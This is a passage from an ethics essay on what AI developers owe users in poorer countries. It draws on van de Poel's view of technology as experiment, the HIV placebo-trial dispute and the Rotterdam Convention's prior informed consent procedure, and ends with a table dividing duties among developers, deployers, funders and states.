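That fear doesn't apply to the Guiding Principles, because states and companies can both have duties at once. Principle 1 requires states to prevent, investigate and punish abuse, and Principle 25 requires them to make sure victims can get an effective remedy. A company that obeys Principle 11 is still subject to both. But her objection does limit what a developer owes. The developer has to deal with harm from its own product but doesn't have to build a country's courts.

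### Releasing a technology as an experiment

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel offers a different reason for caution, which would apply even if every state were strong. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, calls a technology experimental if people have so little experience of using it that they can't easily judge its benefits and risks. His argument runs as follows:

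1. Even careful prediction and testing leave some effects of such a technology unknown.
2. Society discovers those effects only by using it, so introducing it is in practice an experiment on society.
3. Experiments that may harm people need ethical limits.
4. Whoever introduces the technology should therefore meet conditions similar to those for medical research.

Medical researchers ask each participant for consent, but van de Poel thinks individual consent works badly for technology. It may be impossible to identify everyone affected, a single refusal could block something that benefits millions, and nobody can explain risks that are still unknown. He proposes 16 conditions instead. People should know about the experiment, influence it and be able to withdraw, and a body with democratic legitimacy should approve it. Someone has to monitor the effects and be willing to stop the experiment.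 Vulnerable people should be left out, get extra protection or benefit especially from the technology, and anyone who suffers irreversible harm should receive compensation. He treats these conditions as duties that stronger moral reasons can override.

Chatbots can still be experimental for some uses, even though developers could point out that hundreds of millions of people already use them. Van de Poel's discussion of nuclear power suggests a parallel, since engineers have decades of experience with reactors but very little with storing waste for 10,000 years. Likewise, billions of conversations in English provide little experience with dosing advice in Hausa.

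*Editors' Overview* summarises a more technical criticism from Kroes. A scientific experiment involves control over conditions, and the idea of control loses its usual meaning when applied to a mixture of people, institutions and machines. This is a fair objection to the word "experiment", but van de Poel's conditions mostly require people to watch, learn and stop, which they can do without a laboratory's level of control.

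*Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies the framework to AI at work, where withdrawing can be especially hard. A nurse whose employer requires an AI tool may not be free to refuse it, and her patient may not know about it.

### The dispute over HIV trials

The charge that outsiders' caution is paternalist has a well-documented precedent. In 1994 an American-funded trial showed that the drug AZT could cut the transmission of HIV from mother to baby by about two thirds. The full treatment cost about $800 to $1,000 per mother and needed frequent medical checks. Most developing countries couldn't afford it, and about 1,000 babies a day were becoming infected there, according to Time. Researchers therefore tested whether a shorter, cheaper course would work, and most of their trials compared it with a placebo.

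The campaign group Public Citizen attacked 15 studies in Africa, Thailand and the Dominican Republic, according to its *Press Release on Editorial in NEJM on U.S. Double Standard*. In a letter to the American health secretary, it estimated that up to 1,002 babies would die from infections caught in nine American-funded trials. Angell (1997) made a similar attack in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in *The Ethics of Clinical Research in Third World Countries*. As *Can context justify an ethical double standard for clinical research* explains, the critics relied on a standard rule of research ethics that allows a placebo only if there is real uncertainty about whether a treatment works, and the long course of AZT was already known to work.

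The American agencies that paid for the trials replied that women in those places would otherwise have received no preventive drug, so a placebo left them no worse off. They also argued that comparing the drug with a placebo would give a clear answer fastest. *It is not just about “the trial”* describes the risk of comparing the short course with the long one instead. If the short course had proved less effective, researchers might have rejected a treatment that was still much better than nothing.

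In February 1998 one trial found that the short course of AZT cut transmission by 40–50% and cost about $50, according to The New York Review of Books. If a quarter of untreated mothers pass on the virus, a clinic with $80,000 could prevent about 17 infections by giving 100 women the long course, or about 180 by giving 1,600 women the short course. The trials' question was clearly worth answering, but it may not have needed a placebo, since one of the 16 trials under discussion gave AZT to every group.

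One serious objection to the critics was that their position was paternalistic. African researchers had sought American sponsorship for these trials, so stopping the trials would have overridden the people closest to the problem. An American developer or campaigner who blocked a tool that Rwanda's health ministry had chosen could do the same.

A ministry can choose well only if it knows what the developer knows. It also can't consent for each patient, as a trial in Nigeria shows. During a meningitis outbreak in 1996, the drug company Pfizer gave some children its new drug, trovafloxacin, and others a standard one. *Research Misconduct in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* reports that, of 200 children, five died on trovafloxacin and six on the standard drug, so the deaths don't show that the new drug was worse. But families said nobody had told them that their children were in a trial, or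 that the same hospital offered effective treatment for free. Pfizer paid compensation to families in 2011.

*Racist exploitation or exploitation of racism?* objects that the argument over placebos ignored the more basic fact that an effective treatment existed and poor countries couldn't afford it. Governments and researchers in those countries had little power over the price of that treatment, AZT. An AI developer sets its own prices and decides which model a clinic gets and whether anyone monitors it. It therefore can't treat poor local care as a fixed condition that excuses a worse model. If a clinic gets a small model that fails in Hausa because the developer charges too much for one that works, comparing the small model only with no tool at all leaves out the most important alternative, which is the working model at a price the clinic can afford.

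### Prior informed consent

Rules on trade in dangerous chemicals offer a compromise between banning exports and leaving buyers to look after themselves. Multinational Monitor (1984) reported that half a dozen American laws required exporters to notify importing governments about banned or restricted products, or to get their express consent. The Rotterdam Convention, a treaty adopted in 1998 and in effect since 2004, established an international procedure for obtaining such consent for certain pesticides and industrial chemicals.

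Under the treaty, a committee of experts reviews the evidence on a chemical after two countries in different regions report that they have banned or severely restricted it. If the member governments agree to list the chemical, each gets a document on its risks and decides whether to accept imports, refuse them or set conditions. Exporting countries must make their companies respect that decision. A country that refuses imports must also stop making the chemical for its own use, so it can't use the treaty simply to protect local producers.

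Seck notes that proposals for rich countries to regulate their mining companies' conduct overseas are often attacked as imperialist and as unfair to those companies. Prior informed consent answers the charge of imperialism because the importing country makes the choice, while the exporting country provides information and enforces that choice.

The procedure has limits. Listing a chemical requires consensus, and since 2006 a few governments have repeatedly blocked chrysotile, the main kind of asbestos in use. A warning also does little good if nobody in the office that receives it can assess it.

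The AI equivalent would be a short notice before a tool reaches a new country. It would list the languages and tasks the developer has tested, the failures it knows of, and who will monitor the tool. Five developers that each changed their models six times a year would send a ministry 30 notices, which is manageable if the notices cover only sensitive uses such as medical advice, credit and public benefits.

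Governments shouldn't be able to veto everything in these notices. A ministry can reasonably refuse a tool for its own clinics, but a government could use a veto over consumer chatbots to block accurate news. For consumer products, the developer can publish the notice and let people judge for themselves.

### Three hard cases

Suppose 300,000 people use a consumer app in a country where the developer never marketed it, mostly in a language the app doesn't list as supported. The developer didn't choose to launch there, so the experiment argument is weaker than usual, at least until the developer learns of these users. The other arguments apply in full, because the users are owed the same protection as anyone else and the developer can see their conversations. The developer can recognise a user's language even if the user hides their location, so it makes sense to tie the duty to languages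 and start sampling once a language passes a fixed number of medical conversations a month. Below that number, the app can warn users and refuse to answer the most dangerous questions.

When a local firm adapts an open-weight model for its own chatbot, the duty to look for failures falls on the firm, because it controls the chatbot and has the logs, if anyone does. The developer must still test the model in the languages it advertises, publish the faults it knows of and warn people who signed up for safety notices. Under the Guiding Principles, its responsibility for a particular injury depends on the cause. The developer contributed to the harm if the wrong doses were already in the original model, but it probably has only a business link to the harm if the firm's extra training introduced them.

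Castleman argues that corporations should take responsibility for the separate companies that license their technology, which would make an AI developer responsible for the firms that license its model. That is reasonable when the developer signs a contract with the firm and can set conditions, but it is too much to ask when thousands of strangers download the model's weights. The experiment argument adds a reason for more caution before releasing weights, because nobody can withdraw the copies afterwards. But open weights also let a clinic keep patients' records in the country and let local researchers test a model without the developer's permission. For most models, better testing and clear warnings are preferable to keeping the weights private.

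The hardest case is a useful clinic tool that a developer withholds from a country because nobody can monitor it there. None of the four arguments clearly requires the developer to withhold it. Control doesn't oblige a developer to do the impossible, and van de Poel allows experiments on vulnerable people if they particularly benefit. At the 80-to-20 odds in the ministry example, withholding the tool would mean 3.6 more treatment failures per 1,000 patients on average. The Guiding Principles tell a company that is considering ending a relationship to weigh the harm that leaving would do, and it makes sense for a company to weigh the same harm before refusing to start one.

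When people say a tool cannot be monitored, they often mean that nobody has offered to pay for the monitoring. A developer should first estimate the cost of the missing work, such as phoning 200 patients a month, and ask a funder to cover it. If monitoring really is impossible, perhaps because of a war, the developer can describe the gap to the ministry and the clinics and let them decide whether to use the tool. The developer should be more willing to withhold a tool that scores people for loans or benefits, because those people didn't choose it, may gain nothing from it and can't easily escape its mistakes.

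Developers don't have a general duty to offer every product everywhere. Shrader-Frechette's principle of ability might create one when a company could do great good with very little sacrifice, but the other arguments don't.

### Who owes what

The table divides the work among the developer, the deployer, the funder and the state.

| Duty | Who should carry it out | Arguments that support it |
|---|---|---|
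| Look for failures in every widely used language | Whoever holds the conversations: the developer for a hosted model, the deployer for its own copy | All four |
| Test on local languages and conditions before launch | The deployer, with the developer's help | Equal care, Guiding Principles, experiment |
| Warn every affected country about a fault | The developer, then each deployer | Equal care, control, Guiding Principles |
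| Take complaints and compensate people | The deployer, and the developer if its model contributed | Guiding Principles, experiment |
| Get approval from a body that represents the users | The deployer | Experiment |
| Make monitoring and audits a condition of funding | The funder | Control for all funders, plus the Guiding Principles for public ones |
| Investigate, order disclosure and provide courts | The country's own government | Guiding Principles, and its ordinary duties to citizens |
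| Pay for lasting local institutions | Funders and rich governments | Ability to help |

The number of arguments can overstate their combined support, because some share a premise. The arguments from equal care and from the Guiding Principles both depend on the premise that a company's duties don't shrink when the local state is weak, so neither will persuade someone who rejects it. The argument from control doesn't depend on that premise in the same way, so even someone who thinks safety is mainly the state's job has a reason to want developers to sample conversations.

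Duties that rest on only one argument are easier to dispute. Only the experiment argument clearly requires approval from a representative body, and a deployer who thinks its tool is well proven will see no need for that approval. A private foundation's duty to set conditions rests on its control over the money, because the Guiding Principles address states and businesses. Their commentary does cover public development agencies and lenders, and warns that they may add to a country's human rights problems if they ignore the harm their clients do.

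Local institutions have the weakest support, although they may do the most good in the long run. Rich governments and funders can help, but it is hard to say how much they owe or to which countries. Orembo suggests a regional safety institute under the African Union, since few member states could afford their own. Oweke sees a coordinating role for the UN, because a few countries develop AI that many others have to live with. Neither proposal removes a developer's duty to look for failures in the meantime.

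### What developers promise

Google, Microsoft and Meta have all publicly committed to the UN Guiding Principles, but the commitment alone is weak evidence of what a company will do. Meta adopted its human rights policy in March 2021, and about seven months later the posts that endangered Meareg Amare stayed on Facebook even though his son reported them.

The safety frameworks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish deal mainly with catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. Preventing such a disaster protects people in every country, but these frameworks aren't designed to catch errors such as a wrong dose of paracetamol. Orembo distinguishes the risks of a model's abilities from the risks that arise when an institution uses it, and points out that a model can pass every test for the first kind and still cause harm abroad.

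It is unclear whether any leading developer's 2026 policies promise users outside its main markets a minimum level of testing, monitoring or compensation. Some protections are openly unequal. Meta's settlement with the American states requires a default time limit for teenagers there, but not for teenagers in Kenya or Brazil. If a limit protects children in one country at little cost, equal care requires Meta to offer it elsewhere or explain why it wouldn't help there.

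A deployer can ask the developer directly:

- Which languages do you test for dangerous medical answers before each release, and may we see the results?
- How many real conversations in our users' language does someone review each month?
- If you find a fault, whom in this country will you tell, and how soon?
- Can an injured person bring a claim against you in a local court?
- Which of these answers will you put in our contract, and will they still apply when you replace the model?

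Developers can change a published policy at any time, so the deployer can enforce only what is in the contract. People who use a consumer app cannot negotiate a contract, so the developer should publish its answers in the languages they use.
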